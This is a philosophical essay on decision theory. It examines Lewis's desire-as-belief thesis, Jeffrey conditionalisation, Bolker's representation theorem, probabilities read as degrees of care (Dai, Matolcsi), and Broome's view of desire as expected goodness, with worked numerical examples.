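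In *Jeffrey conditionalization, the principal principle, the desire as belief thesis* (2013), Ittay Nissan-Rozen shows that Jeffrey conditionalisation does not preserve the Principal Principle. He argues that Lewis's reasons for rejecting desire-as-belief and Adams's thesis therefore apply to Lewis's own Principal Principle too. Adams's thesis equates the probability of "if A, then B" with the probability of B given A.

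The Principal Principle can fail when an agent updates by Jeffrey conditionalisation. For example, an agent may have credence 1/2 that a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.2 and credence 1/2 that it is 0.8, so her expected chance of heads and her credence in heads are both 0.5. After the toss she glimpses the coin in poor light, and her credence in heads rises to 0.9. Jeffrey conditionalisation keeps her credences given heads and given tails fixed. Her credence that the chance of heads was 0.8 is 0.8 given heads and 0.2 given tails, so her new credence that it was 0.8 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Her expected chance of heads is now 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644, which no longer matches her credence of 0.9 in heads.

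Lewis could reply that the glimpse was inadmissible evidence. His principle needs a proviso excluding such evidence anyway, because without one it fails even under ordinary conditionalisation. Russell and Hawthorne consider a rule with no proviso, which says that an agent's credence in A, given that the probability of A is x, must always be x. If she learns that the coin landed tails, her credence in heads is 0 on every supposition she has not ruled out. To obey the rule, she would have to rule out every probability of heads above 0.

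But a defender of desire-as-belief can ask for a proviso too, and Bradley and List have in effect supplied one, under which mixed evidence is inadmissible and the thesis applies only to agents who have none. Lewis could not then object simply that some rational change of mind breaks the match between desire and belief. He had relied on a similar objection to equations about conditionals in *Probabilities of Conditionals II*. He agreed there that the equations need hold only for credences that represent a possible system of belief, but said that new evidence should change belief by conditionalisation.

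The argument seems to me to succeed against Lewis's reasoning as he stated it, but it gives less support to the thesis. Under the Principal Principle, a rational agent's credences need not always match the chances she expects. But anti-Humeans, as Lewis describes them, claim a necessary connection between believing something good and wanting it. The connection isn't necessary if it lapses whenever someone answers a question that mixes facts with values.

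### Whether invariance is true

Bradley and List also have a reply that does not restrict the evidence. They argue that if A and A° are correlated, it is unsurprising that learning A changes how much the agent wants it. There is then no reason to accept Invariance, yet Lewis needs it precisely when A and A° are correlated. They conclude that his argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound."

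On the fixed scale this does not follow. Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 in A°, but 0.8 in A° given A, because she trusts the planners. When she learns that the dam is going ahead, her credence in A° rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but her desire for the dam stays at 0.8. Her desire would change only if learning changed the values of individual worlds.

Bradley and List suggest that the values of worlds can change, and give the example of judging athletes by their results in a decathlon. Someone who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump would like high-jumping to count for more. If she learned that she would run a superb 100 metres, she might prefer sprinting to count for more. But "high-jumping counts for more" is true in many worlds, and its desirability is an average over them. A world in which she runs superbly and sprinting counts for more is as good for her as it was before;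 she only thinks it more likely. The example therefore does not show that the values of worlds change.

Lewis's own defence of invariance relies on the claim that a maximally specific case settles what is good in it, as well as all the ordinary facts. He considers a case in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer excruciating pain for ever. He says he has to value this case highly, because by hypothesis pain is good in it. He thinks that pain is not good, so he gives the case almost no credence, but this does not lower the value he assigns to it.

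Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this requires a strange kind of proposition, one that evaluates itself. If a case must settle the goodness of everything true in it, it must settle whether it is good that rain is good, and so on, until it includes a claim about its own goodness. Anti-Humeans can accept propositions such as "it would be good if it rained" without accepting self-evaluating ones, and Bradley and List's construction has none.

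This is a good answer to the claim that anti-Humeans are committed to invariance, but it doesn't affect the dam example. That example assigned 1 directly to the world with a good dam, without including in that world any claim about its own goodness. It required only that conditionalisation not change such assignments.

### Desirability as news value

H. Orri Stefánsson had already argued in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014) that invariance fails on the most common interpretations of desirability and is inconsistent with Jeffrey's decision theory, although Jeffrey accepted a thesis that implies invariance.

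Bradley and Stefánsson's version of the argument starts from the tautology. For any proposition B,

V(tautology) = V(B) × C(B) + V(not-B) × C(not-B).

As C(B) approaches 1, the last term approaches 0, so V(B) approaches the desirability of the tautology. If that desirability is fixed at 0, as it usually is, V(B) must end up at 0 however good B is.

One of Bradley and Stefánsson's examples is surviving the day. Suppose survival is 100 points better than death. If the agent gives each credence 1/2, survival has desirability 50 and death −50. If her credence in survival is 0.99, survival has desirability 1 and death −99. This fits the idea of news value, because she would hardly be excited to hear that she will survive but would be devastated to hear that she won't. When she is certain of survival, its desirability is 0. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where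 Socrates holds that people desire only what they do not have. They also find it in economists' habit of measuring desire for a thing by what someone would give up to get it, since nobody would give up much for what she knows she already has.

Schwarz sees this as only a choice between keeping the values of worlds fixed and keeping the value of the tautology fixed. Bradley and Stefánsson nearly agree. They say that invariance fails because of how Jeffrey assigns numbers to desirability, and that the agent's ranking of worlds can stay the same throughout. In the survival example, the difference between life and death was 100 points at every stage.

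I think Schwarz is right about the mathematics. Lewis's proof is consistent, because it uses a fixed scale on which invariance follows from Jeffrey's averaging rule. But one can still object that the proof does not measure desire as news value. If we take that objection seriously, we should ask whether the thesis holds on the scale its critics prefer.

### The thesis without invariance

The re-zeroed scale does worse. Learning that the dam is going ahead sets V(A) to 0 on this scale, but in the original dam example the agent's new credence in A° is C(A° | A) = 1/2. To avoid a mismatch for every A she might learn, she would need credence 0 in A° given A, which means being certain that nothing good is ever true. Russell and Hawthorne derived this claim, Converse Pessimism, from Good News, but here it follows in one step, without mixed evidence.

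Bradley and Stefánsson say that the tautology's constant desirability does not have to be 0. Let it be k, a number from 0 to 1. Anything the agent is certain of then has desirability k. Suppose she learns that the dam would be good, and then that it is going ahead. Her credence in A° is 1, so the thesis requires k to be 1. If she had instead learned that the dam would not be good, and then that it was going ahead, her credence in A° would be 0, so k would have to be 0. No value of k works for an agent who could learn either. So the simple thesis fails whether or not invariance holds, as long as A° stays the same proposition.

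Re-zeroing does not rescue Good News or Comparative Value either, because each only compares two desirabilities, and subtracting the same number from both does not change the comparison.

Invariance fails on every scale for the measure that causal decision theorists use to judge acts. This measure replaces the credence in a world given A with the credence that the world would be actual if A were true. Newcomb's problem shows the difference. An agent may take both of two boxes or only the second. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor foresaw that she would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Suppose she has credence 1/2 that the million is there. Since her choice cannot change what is in the boxes, taking both has a value of $501,000 on the causal measure. When she learns that she will take both, she becomes almost certain that the million is missing,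 and the value of taking both falls to little more than $1,000.

This is why Williams needed a modified argument against the causal version of the thesis.

### Two friends overboard

Bradley and Stefánsson also have an objection that applies to both the evidential and causal versions and involves no learning. Suppose you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, who both fall overboard. Without help, both will probably drown. You care about them equally, and you are almost certain (say, 0.95) that it would be good for Ann to survive, and just as certain that it would be good for Bob to survive. You also think it about twice as desirable for both to survive as for just one.

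If the strength of a desire equals your credence that its object would be good, your desire for Ann's survival is 0.95. Your desire that both survive should be about 1.9, so your credence that this would be good should also be about 1.9, which is impossible because no credence can be above 1.

A defender could say that you ought to be less confident that Ann's survival would be good, but your credence would have to be no more than about 1/2, as if it were a coin toss. With six friends in the water, your credence for each could be no more than about 1/6. A defender could also insist that Ann's survival belongs in the bottom half of the desirability scale, but the thesis then requires a correspondingly low credence, so the result is the same.

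Two survivors seem much better than one. Most people who had just pulled one friend out of the sea would go to great lengths to reach the other, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational. There can be exceptions. If Ann and Bob hated each other, for example, each might be happier without the other. But for the judgement to be mistaken in general, the difference would have to be tiny in every case. If you had credence 0.9 that Ann's survival would be good and 0.95 that the survival of both would be, having both would be only about 5 per cent more desirable than having Ann.

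The most technical reply is that "twice as desirable" is meaningless, since moving the zero of a desirability scale changes the ratios on it. Bradley and Stefánsson grant this but answer that the thesis itself fixes the scale, with zero at what is certainly bad and one at what is certainly good. If it is certainly bad for both friends to drown, then saying that both surviving is twice as desirable as Ann alone surviving means that you are indifferent between Ann alone surviving and an even chance of both surviving or neither.

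I find this objection convincing. The fault is allowing only two levels of goodness, so that one rescue and two rescues both count simply as good. If goodness comes in degrees, you can be almost certain that Ann's survival would be good and that the survival of both would be much better. But adding levels does not alone solve the problem about learning. The all-or-nothing dam example is a special case of graded goodness, so a graded thesis that sets V(A) equal to the expected goodness of A, averaged over all worlds, still fails when the official answers.

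### A tie that survives learning

Since C(A°) depends on worlds without a dam and V(A) does not, an obvious remedy is to leave those worlds out of the belief too. Campbell discusses a proposal of this kind by Huw Price:

V(A) = C(A° | A).

This holds in the original dam example and still does after any evidence that leaves A possible, so conditionalisation is all the agent needs on the fixed scale. Both sides stayed at 1/2 when the official said "A or A°", and both rose to 1 when the agent learned that the council builds a dam if and only if it would be good.

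Lewis replied, on Campbell's account, that Price's equation is another way of writing

V(A) = C(G | A),

where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. With two levels of goodness it is easy to see why. The equation has to hold for an agent who has narrowed the possibilities down to a single world in which A is true, so A° must be true there exactly when that world has value 1. Among the worlds where A is true, A° therefore just picks out the good ones, whatever A is.

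Lewis did not try to refute this second equation, but he thought it "not the right form of anti-Humeanism." If G is the same for everyone, two rational people with the same credences must want the same things. He was looking for an opponent who derives desires from beliefs but still allows equally rational and well-informed people to value different things.

Campbell's own argument leads to nearly the same equation, V(A) = C(H | A), where H is the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. He also relies on it to say that Lewis's four-cell table begs the question.

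But a proof by contradiction can start from an agent whom the target thesis would rule out, as long as she is clearly possible and rational. Someone who is unsure about a dam, and unsure whether it would be good, seems to be both. If the thesis implies that she cannot have the credences in the table, that is a reason to doubt the thesis.

Campbell expects Lewis to object that V(A) = C(H | A) is again the wrong form of anti-Humeanism. He answers that the objection rests on confusing the claim that a single H fits every rational agent with the weaker claim that every rational agent has some H that fits her. Only the weaker claim follows from his argument, because he takes Lewis to let A° vary from person to person. One agent's H might be that most people flourish, and another's that wild places stay wild. They could agree in all their credences and still disagree about the dam. Hájek and Pettit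 instead read Lewis as using one A° for everybody.

The original thesis faces a problem even on Campbell's reading. If an agent's H and A° stay the same while she learns, his equation C(A°) = C(H | A) fails for her, whatever is true of other people. His argument is better used to replace the belief that the dam is good with the conditional belief that things are good given the dam.

That replacement does not depend on invariance. On the re-zeroed scale the equation becomes V(A) = C(H | A) − C(H), so the agent desires the dam to the degree that it would raise her credence that things are good. If that credence is 0.4 overall and 0.5 given the dam, her desire for the dam is 0.1. After she learns that the dam is going ahead, both credences are 0.5 and her desire is 0. The equation holds before and after she learns this, and H keeps the same meaning. Bradley and Stefánsson instead keep the equation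 without the subtraction and let the content of "good" change.

However, a Humean can accept V(A) = C(H | A) too. For any agent with two levels of value, let H be the set of worlds to which she gives the higher one. The equation then follows from Jeffrey's averaging rule, whatever she cares about. Bradley and Stefánsson make the same observation about John Broome's graded version, which equates desire with expected goodness given A. Once we sort the worlds by how good they are, it restates Jeffrey's formula. Conditionalisation preserves equations like these because they don't specify which worlds count as good. An anti-Humean who wants a stronger claim has to add that H is fixed by what is really good, or by the agent's beliefs about that.

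## Credences that already have value mixed into them

So far the agent's credences have been free of value, and the question was whether her belief that something is good could continue to match her desire for it. The engineer who works with a 10 per cent chance of a dam burst, although her evidence supports 2 per cent, has a different problem because value is mixed into the credence itself.

Suppose a burst has desirability −98 for her and no burst has desirability 2. Weighted by her credences of 0.02 and 0.98, these average 0. If she raises her credence in a burst to 0.1 and changes its desirability to −19.6, the product of the two is still −1.96. With a matching adjustment to the desirability of no burst, her preferences do not change. She would count the danger twice only if she raised the credence to 0.1 and kept the desirability at −98.

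### How much preferences leave open

The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms for Jeffrey's decision theory, which people therefore often call the Jeffrey-Bolker theory. He proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, some credence function C and desirability function V represent them. He also proved which other pairs represent the same preferences. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives a form of the result that amounts to this:

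C'(X) = C(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V'(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

The constants a, b, c and d must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, so that V' ranks propositions in the same order as V. Second, cV(T) + d must equal 1, where T is the tautology, so that the new credences sum to 1. Third, cV(X) + d must be positive for every proposition X in the agent's preference ranking, so that no credence becomes zero or negative.

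The constant c controls how much value goes into the credences. If c is 0, then d is 1, the credences don't change, and the desirabilities change only their zero and unit. A positive c raises the agent's credence in whatever she likes, and a negative c raises her credence in whatever she fears. The engineer's 10 per cent comes from c = −2/49 and d = 1.

C' still obeys the probability axioms because the product C(X) × V(X) adds up in the same way as credence does. If X and Y cannot both be true, the product for "X or Y" is the product for X plus the product for Y. C' is c times this product plus d times the old credence, so it adds up too. C' × V' also adds up this way, so V' is still an average of the kind Jeffrey's rule requires, with the new credences as weights.

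Bolker's uniqueness theorem rules out any other pairs, provided that the agent's propositions can always be divided further, as "I go for a swim" divides into swimming with cramp and swimming without it. In examples with only a few indivisible worlds, the formulas still preserve her preferences, but other changes may preserve them too.

Broome describes a test that helps to explain why preferences leave this freedom. The test starts with two incompatible propositions that the agent finds equally desirable, and joins each by "or" to a third proposition that excludes both and is better or worse than they are. The two disjunctions are equally desirable exactly when the original propositions are equally likely. Mixing value into the credences multiplies the credences of equally desirable propositions by the same factor, so it cannot change the result. It can change how likely a good outcome is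 relative to a bad one, but the test cannot detect this because it works only for equally desirable propositions.

Other decision theories close the gap by requiring the agent to have more preferences. In Leonard Savage's theory, she must rank gambles that attach any outcome to any event, so we could offer her a choice between a prize if the dam bursts and the same prize if a die lands on six, and see which she takes. Broome objects that some of these gambles are causally impossible, such as one that makes tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his own theory was that the agent never has to imagine such things.

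In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's preferences fix her credences if and only if her desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. In that case, any c other than 0 would make some credence negative. Broome regards such preferences as permissible in the theory, because the usual paradox about infinite expected value needs a gamble with artificially chosen probabilities, and Jeffrey's theory has no such gambles. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks there are compelling reasons never to have unbounded preferences, citing a version of the same paradox. If he is right, every rational agent's preferences leave her credences open.

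### What learning does to the mixture

Conditionalisation treats mixed credences differently from the pure ones they came from. The following example is this report's own, not Bolker's or Broome's.

A gambler wins if two fair coins match and loses if they differ. She gives each of the four worlds credence 1/4, and a world has value 1 if she wins and −1 if she loses. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1, the mixed figures are as follows.

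| World | C | V | C' | V' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both heads | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| both tails | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| heads, then tails | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| tails, then heads | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |

The two pairs of functions rank every proposition in the same order, but they differ on whether one coin's result is evidence about the other's. The coins are independent under the pure credences. Under the mixed ones, the credence that the second coin landed heads, given that the first did, is (3/8)/(3/8 + 1/8) = 3/4.

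Now the gambler learns that at least one coin landed heads. Her pure credences become 1/3 for each remaining world. If she conditionalises her mixed credences instead, they become 3/5 for two heads and 1/5 for each of the other two worlds.

She could also start from the pure credences and mix value in again. The news removed one of her two ways of winning, so her overall situation now has desirability −1/3. Re-zeroing adds 1/3 to every value, so the worlds have values 4/3, −2/3 and −2/3. The same formula, with c = 1/2 and d = 1, multiplies the pure credences by 5/3, 2/3 and 2/3. The results are 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9, which differ from those conditionalisation gave.

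| World | Pure credence | Mixed credence, conditionalised | Mixed credence, worked out afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| both heads | 1/3 | 3/5 | 5/9 |
| heads, then tails | 1/3 | 1/5 | 2/9 |
| tails, then heads | 1/3 | 1/5 | 2/9 |

Both answers represent her preferences correctly. With the conditionalised figures, the worlds keep their mixed values of 2/3, −2 and −2, "the first coin landed heads" has desirability 0, and her overall situation has −2/5. With the figures worked out afresh, the worlds have values of 4/5, −1 and −1, "the first coin landed heads" has desirability 2/7, and her overall situation has 0. The order from best to worst is the same in both cases: a sure win, "the first coin landed heads", her overall situation, and a sure loss.

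Conditionalising on E changes the amount of value in the credences. On the re-zeroed scale, c becomes c/(1 + cV(E)), which here is 3/5 instead of 1/2. Bad news therefore makes a positive c larger, and good news makes it smaller. To keep c at 1/2, the gambler must then multiply her credence in both heads by 25/27 and each of the others by 10/9. These factors depend on how much she stood to win or lose, so she cannot work them out from the evidence alone.

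The further step is needed only because she re-zeroes the values. If she leaves them at 1 and −1, applies the old factors of 3/2 and 1/2 to the pure credences and scales the results to sum to 1, she gets 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 again. So an agent with mixed credences can conditionalise them and keep her preferences consistent, but she cannot in general also keep using one mixing formula that measures value relative to her current position.

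### Probabilities as degrees of concern

We can recover the gambler's pure credences by setting c to 0. On a more radical proposal, a probability is itself a kind of value, so there are no pure credences to recover.

Wei Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, lists four things that the weights on possible worlds might mean. If only one world is real, the weights could be beliefs about which one it is. If all of them are real, the weights could be beliefs about which one the agent is in. If some worlds are more real than others, the weights could measure how real each is. Dai leans towards a fourth reading, in which all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

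An agent can care more about a world, in this sense, without hoping that it is the actual one. If she gives rainy worlds three times the weight of dry ones, she counts a benefit in a rainy world three times as heavily as the same benefit in a dry one, though she may still dislike rain. Someone with credence 3/4 in rain weights benefits the same way when she calculates expected value. For a single choice, then, the same option comes out best whether the weights are read as degrees of caring or as credences.

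Dai prefers the fourth reading because the weights have to start somewhere. Before the agent has observed anything, she is supposed to be completely ignorant, yet any set of weights favours some worlds over others. Even a rule that favours simple worlds needs a language in which to measure simplicity, and she has no basis for choosing one. Arbitrary weights look like a mistake if they are beliefs, but people are allowed arbitrary values. Dai admits that this reading may only turn the hard problem of choosing weights into a problem about values, which may never be solved.

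In the discussion under Dai's post, a critic asked why a person who could choose her weights would not put them all on worlds where everything turns out well. Dai answered that such a person does not in fact care only about those worlds, and that calling the weights values does not let her choose them at will. He asked whether you would start spending your money on lottery tickets if someone proved to you that all possible worlds were real. This is a fair answer to the charge that the view permits wishful thinking in practice, but it leaves open what would be wrong with a person who really did care only about the worlds where her ticket wins.

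### Why an observation should end concern

If the weights are beliefs about which world is real, an agent who sees rain should give the dry worlds no weight, because she has learned that they are not real. If the weights instead measure how much she cares about each world, seeing rain still narrows down which world she might be in, but she may wonder why that should make people in the other worlds matter less.

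One answer is that it usually makes no practical difference whether she still cares about the dry worlds after seeing rain. Suppose she keeps her original weights, and nothing she can now do affects those worlds. They then add the same amount to the total for every option, so she can leave them out and scale up the remaining weights without changing which option ranks highest. Conditionalisation recommends this same calculation, so in such cases it is a shortcut for an agent whose concern has not changed.

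The shortcut fails when what an agent would do after one observation affects what happens after another. In counterfactual mugging, a standard puzzle, a perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $1,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after heads. On her original weights, a policy of paying is worth 1/2 × −$100 + 1/2 × $1,000 = $450, and refusing is worth $0. If the coin lands heads, she will still pay if she keeps those weights and chooses among whole policies. If she conditionalises instead, she gives the tails world no weight, so she sees only a loss of $100 and refuses.

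The agent who pays the $100 is following updateless decision theory, or something close to it. Dai says that maximising expected utility with Bayesian updating approximates this theory and works in most situations. He also thinks the theory fits naturally with reading probabilities as how much an agent cares about each world, since someone who gets nothing for her $100 in this world can still care about the world where the predictor pays.

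However, someone can accept either idea without the other. She may care only about worlds compatible with what she has seen, much as a parent cares more about her own child than about a stranger's. She would then conditionalise and refuse to pay, although each observation would change her values. Conversely, someone who believes that only one world is real may still pay, because she thinks it rational to carry out the policy that was best when she chose it. The concern reading therefore removes one reason for conditionalising but does not by itself determine what to do.

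Matolcsi (2026), in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, develops a version called Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. The agent adds up the effects of a decision, and of all decisions logically correlated with it, across every world she cares about. Observations change how much influence she thinks she has in those worlds, but not how much she cares about them.

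Matolcsi puts only about 0.1 per cent of his concern on worlds according to their mathematical simplicity, and the rest on worlds he cares about for other reasons, such as how dramatic they are. But his surroundings look like a world that runs on a few simple laws. He can therefore act directly on the simple worlds, but can affect a dramatic one only if some odd story is true, for instance that a deity in that world has created a simple one and will later let its inhabitants out. He gives such stories a weight of 0.1 per cent and cuts it to a quarter because they are so contrived. Multiplied by this weight, the 99.9 per cent of his concern that is on other worlds shrinks to roughly 0.025 per cent, against 0.1 per cent for the simple worlds, so about 80 per cent of his influence is on simple worlds. Further considerations, including how hard it is to know what would help the other worlds,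 bring this to about 99 per cent. He says that the numbers are more or less made up.

The first of these steps has the same arithmetic as conditionalisation. An agent might start with credence 0.001 that the world is simple, and assign her observations probability 1 if it is and 0.00025 if it is not. After conditionalising on those observations, she would also have a credence of about 0.8 that the world is simple. Matolcsi has moved the update from what he believes to what he can affect, and for ordinary decisions this makes no difference.

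### Sleeping Beauty's chocolate

The case for merging probability with value also rests on how people measure probabilities. Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) considers defining an agent's probability for an event by the odds at which she is indifferent between betting for it and betting against it. He is sympathetic to this approach but argues that no version of it works in every case, because the odds also depend on what the agent values.

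Bets for money are the easiest case. Someone who thinks hyperinflation is quite likely may still prefer a bet that pays one dollar if it doesn't happen over a bet that pays ten dollars if it does, since ten dollars would then buy very little. Matolcsi therefore tries a prize that keeps its value, a piece of chocolate. The agent compares two offers: getting the chocolate if the event happens, or getting it if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. Her probability for the event is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two.

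The Sleeping Beauty problem shows how this goes wrong. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking a drug makes her forget it. People disagree about what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. Some say 1/2, because the coin is fair. Others say 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the wakings would follow heads.

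Betting with money gives Beauty a credence of 1/3 in heads. If she wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails at each waking, she is equally likely to win $2 once or lose $1 twice, so she breaks even on average.

With chocolate, the answer depends on what she thinks of eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it both times. If that is exactly twice as good as eating it once, the bet on heads is worth 1/2 and the random number is worth p/2 + (2p)/2, so p is 1/3. If the second identical experience adds nothing, then after tails all that matters is whether she gets chocolate at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². This gives

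1/2 = p/2 + (1 − (1 − p)²)/2,

and p is about 0.382. If she thinks the second chocolate is worth half as much as the first, p is about 0.354.

Beauty's view of forgotten chocolate has nothing to do with the coin, yet it changes her "probability" of heads. Matolcsi then tries a prize even further from ordinary life, a happy planet that appears far away and that nothing on Earth affects. He thinks this gives 1/3 again for Sleeping Beauty, but other questions are harder. If the agent is asking whether they live in a simulation, it is unclear whether the planet should appear inside the simulation or outside it. If they are asking how many alien civilisations exist, one more planet may be worth less when there are already many. He concludes that probabilities are a useful abstraction for everyday questions, such as whether it will rain, but that for the stranger questions we should ask directly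 which action leads to a better world.

### Two states with different jobs

The argument works against defining probability by bets, but it gives less support to replacing probability with something else. One commenter on Matolcsi's post objected that winning hypothetical bets and measuring how likely something is are different ideas, even when they give the same number. If Beauty's odds change while her opinion of the coin does not, the natural conclusion is that the odds reflected two things at once.

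Joyce makes the same objection to the view that preferences settle what an agent believes. If that view were right, then in Jeffrey's theory a person with mild desires could have no opinion about whether a very good outcome is more likely than a very bad one. She could form one only by wanting things more intensely, which is absurd. Joyce also describes a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire. He can still think some events unlikely and treat one thing as evidence for another, although he has no preferences from which to derive a credence.

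Joyce's remedy is to put requirements directly on belief. The agent ranks propositions by confidence as well as by preference. One requirement is that if Z is incompatible with both X and Y, she is at least as confident of X as of Y exactly when she is at least as confident of "X or Z" as of "Y or Z". With a few further conditions, including one that allows propositions to be divided without end, a theorem by Villegas shows that only one credence function fits her confidence ranking. In the coin example, a single comparison is enough, because the gambler is as confident of "both heads" as of "heads, then tails", and only c = 0 gives them equal credence.

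Someone sympathetic to Matolcsi can ask whether confidence is anything more than a readiness to act. Matolcsi treats expecting an event as betting one's time on thinking about it, and surprise as losing that bet. But the time people spend thinking about an event also depends on the stakes. A parent may spend hours planning for an illness she knows her child is very unlikely to get, and no time on tomorrow's almost certain drizzle.

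Belief and value also change for different reasons. Suppose the gambler switches sides before either coin is tossed, so she now wins if the coins differ. With c still at 1/2, her mixed credence that both will land heads drops from 3/8 to 1/8, although she has learned nothing about the coins. If she records many such pairs of tosses, about a quarter will come up both heads whichever side she takes, which matches her pure credence but neither of her mixed ones.

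For the same reason, it is hard to accept that all probabilities are degrees of concern. Matolcsi says that a friend who gives a 50 per cent chance to Bigfoot being in the next room must be wrong in some important sense. We would normally tell him to open the door and look. But if his 50 per cent only measures how much he cares about worlds with Bigfoot next door, he may have made no mistake.

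## Keeping values in a separate state and recomputing desires

The simplest remedy for Lewis's problem is to stop requiring any credence to equal a desire. The agent has one function for her beliefs and another for the values of complete worlds, and she works out her desires from the two. When she learns E, she does three things:

1. She conditionalises her credences on E.
2. She leaves the value of every complete world as it was.
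3. She recalculates the desirability of each proposition by averaging the values of its worlds, weighted by her new credences.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the idea by distinguishing basic desires from derived ones. Someone who wants a hammer so that she can hang a picture has a derived desire, which will disappear if she learns the picture has a stand. Her desire to be rid of a headache is usually basic. The values of complete worlds represent her basic desires, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that any such values are compatible with any credences. So nothing she learns can force her into a combination of beliefs and values that the theory forbids.

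Derived desires can still change a great deal. In one of the exercises there, you want to be invited to a party, stop wanting to be when you hear that Bob will be there, and want to be again when you hear that there will be free beer. Suppose that the party itself is worth 3 to you, Bob's company −5 and free beer 4, and that a night at home is worth 0. You start with credence 0.2 that Bob will come and, independently, 0.1 that the beer will be free. The invitation then has desirability 3 − 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. The news about Bob lowers it to −1.6 and the news about the beer raises it to 2, although the values you assign to Bob's company and free beer stay the same.

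The procedure also allows a single piece of evidence to change both how likely someone thinks an outcome is and how much they want it. Lewis proved that the desire-as-belief thesis rules this out. Piller's *Doing What Is Best* retells Lewis's case of Stanley, who has often escaped the anger of pirates by claiming to be an orphan. When Frederic learns that this is a lie, he thinks it more likely that the pirates will be angry with Stanley, and he also wants it more because he thinks Stanley deserves it.

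Recomputing desires makes this easy. Let the pirates' anger have value 1 if Stanley is lying and 0 if he isn't. Frederic has credence 0.2 that Stanley is lying, and thinks the pirates have a 0.6 chance of being angry if he is and a 0.1 chance if he isn't. His credence that they will be angry is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2, and his desire for it is 0.12/0.2 = 0.6. When he learns that Stanley is lying, his credence rises to 0.6 and his desire to 1.

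### The dam again

In the dam example, the procedure gives the same numbers as before. After the official says that "A or A°" is true, V(A) is still 1/2 and C(A°) is 2/3. The two values no longer conflict, because nothing requires them to be equal.

She has become more confident that the dam is good, but she does not want it more than before. This may seem odd, but we have not yet given values to the worlds without a dam. Suppose leaving the valley alone has value 0 if the dam would have been good and 1 if it would not have been.

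| World | Value | Credence before | Credence after "A or A°" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dam built, and good | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| dam built, and not good | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| no dam, though it would have been good | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| no dam, and it would not have been good | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |

The desirability of "no dam" has fallen from 1/2 to 0, so she now prefers having the dam, where before she was indifferent. The official's answer changed what she wants by making the alternative to the dam worse.

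A weaker rule, that she should prefer the dam whenever she thinks it more likely than not to be good, also fails. Suppose she has credence 0.9 that the council will build the dam, 0.6 that it is good if they build it, and 0.2 that it would have been good if they don't. Her credence in A° is then (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.56. But the dam has desirability 0.6 and "no dam" has 0.8, because a decision not to build would be strong evidence that the valley was worth keeping.

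### Desire as expected goodness

Someone who thinks that rational desires should follow the good can still say so. She only has to put the requirement on the values of worlds. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, holds that Humeans and anti-Humeans alike should accept that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she expects it to be good. Let G_i be the proposition that the actual world is good to degree i. Then

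V(A) = the sum, over all degrees i, of i × C(G_i | A).

In the case of the two friends who fall overboard, suppose that a world is good to degree 0 if both drown, 0.5 if only one survives, and 1 if both survive. If your credence that Bob survives given that Ann does is 0.4, your desire for Ann's survival is 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.7, and your desire for the survival of both is 1. You can therefore be certain that Ann's survival would be good to some degree and still desire the survival of both considerably more, which the two-level thesis did not allow.

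Every world in "A and G_i" has value i, so this is Jeffrey's rule applied to worlds sorted by goodness, as Bradley and Stefánsson point out. It still holds after the agent conditionalises. On the re-zeroed scale, it holds if we subtract the goodness the agent expects overall.

Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's rule, so it cannot settle the dispute between Humeans and anti-Humeans, and Broome does not think it should. As Bradley and Stefánsson quote him, the two sides differ over "what ultimately determines the goodness of a world." Humeans say it is people's desires, and anti-Humeans deny this. Two engineers may agree on every probability about the dam and still want different things, because one ranks worlds by the price of electricity and the other by the number of salmon. Broome's formula is consistent with both rankings. An anti-Humean who says one engineer is mistaken needs a separate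 argument about which ranking is correct.

Broome also says that neither side needs the desire-as-belief thesis, because "an expectation is not a belief" (quoted by Piller). Your desire of 0.7 for Ann's survival is an average of degrees of goodness, and you need not believe any proposition to degree 0.7. Broome warns against treating C(G_i | A) as your credence in a further proposition, "A is good to degree i", because Lewis's results about conditionals show that no proposition with a fixed content can keep matching a conditional credence as the agent learns.

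Piller agrees with Broome about what anti-Humeans believe but thinks Broome concedes too much. If I deliberate about what to do and conclude that one option is best, I ought to want to take it; otherwise deliberating would be pointless. Piller thinks this holds even for a Humean, who measures "best" by her own desires. If no belief could commit a rational person to a desire, even someone who correctly worked out which option had the highest expected utility would not be committed to wanting it. He concludes that Lewis's argument, if it worked, would refute every plausible theory of practical reason.

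To keep the commitment, Piller distinguishes VAL(A), how valuable A is regardless of what anyone wants, from DES(A), the rational degree of desire for A. If an agent is certain that VAL(A) is j, DES(A) should be j. This is compatible with learning as long as VAL, like DES, is an average, which he argues any sensible measure of value must be. For example, a lottery ticket becomes more valuable when someone announces that it has won.

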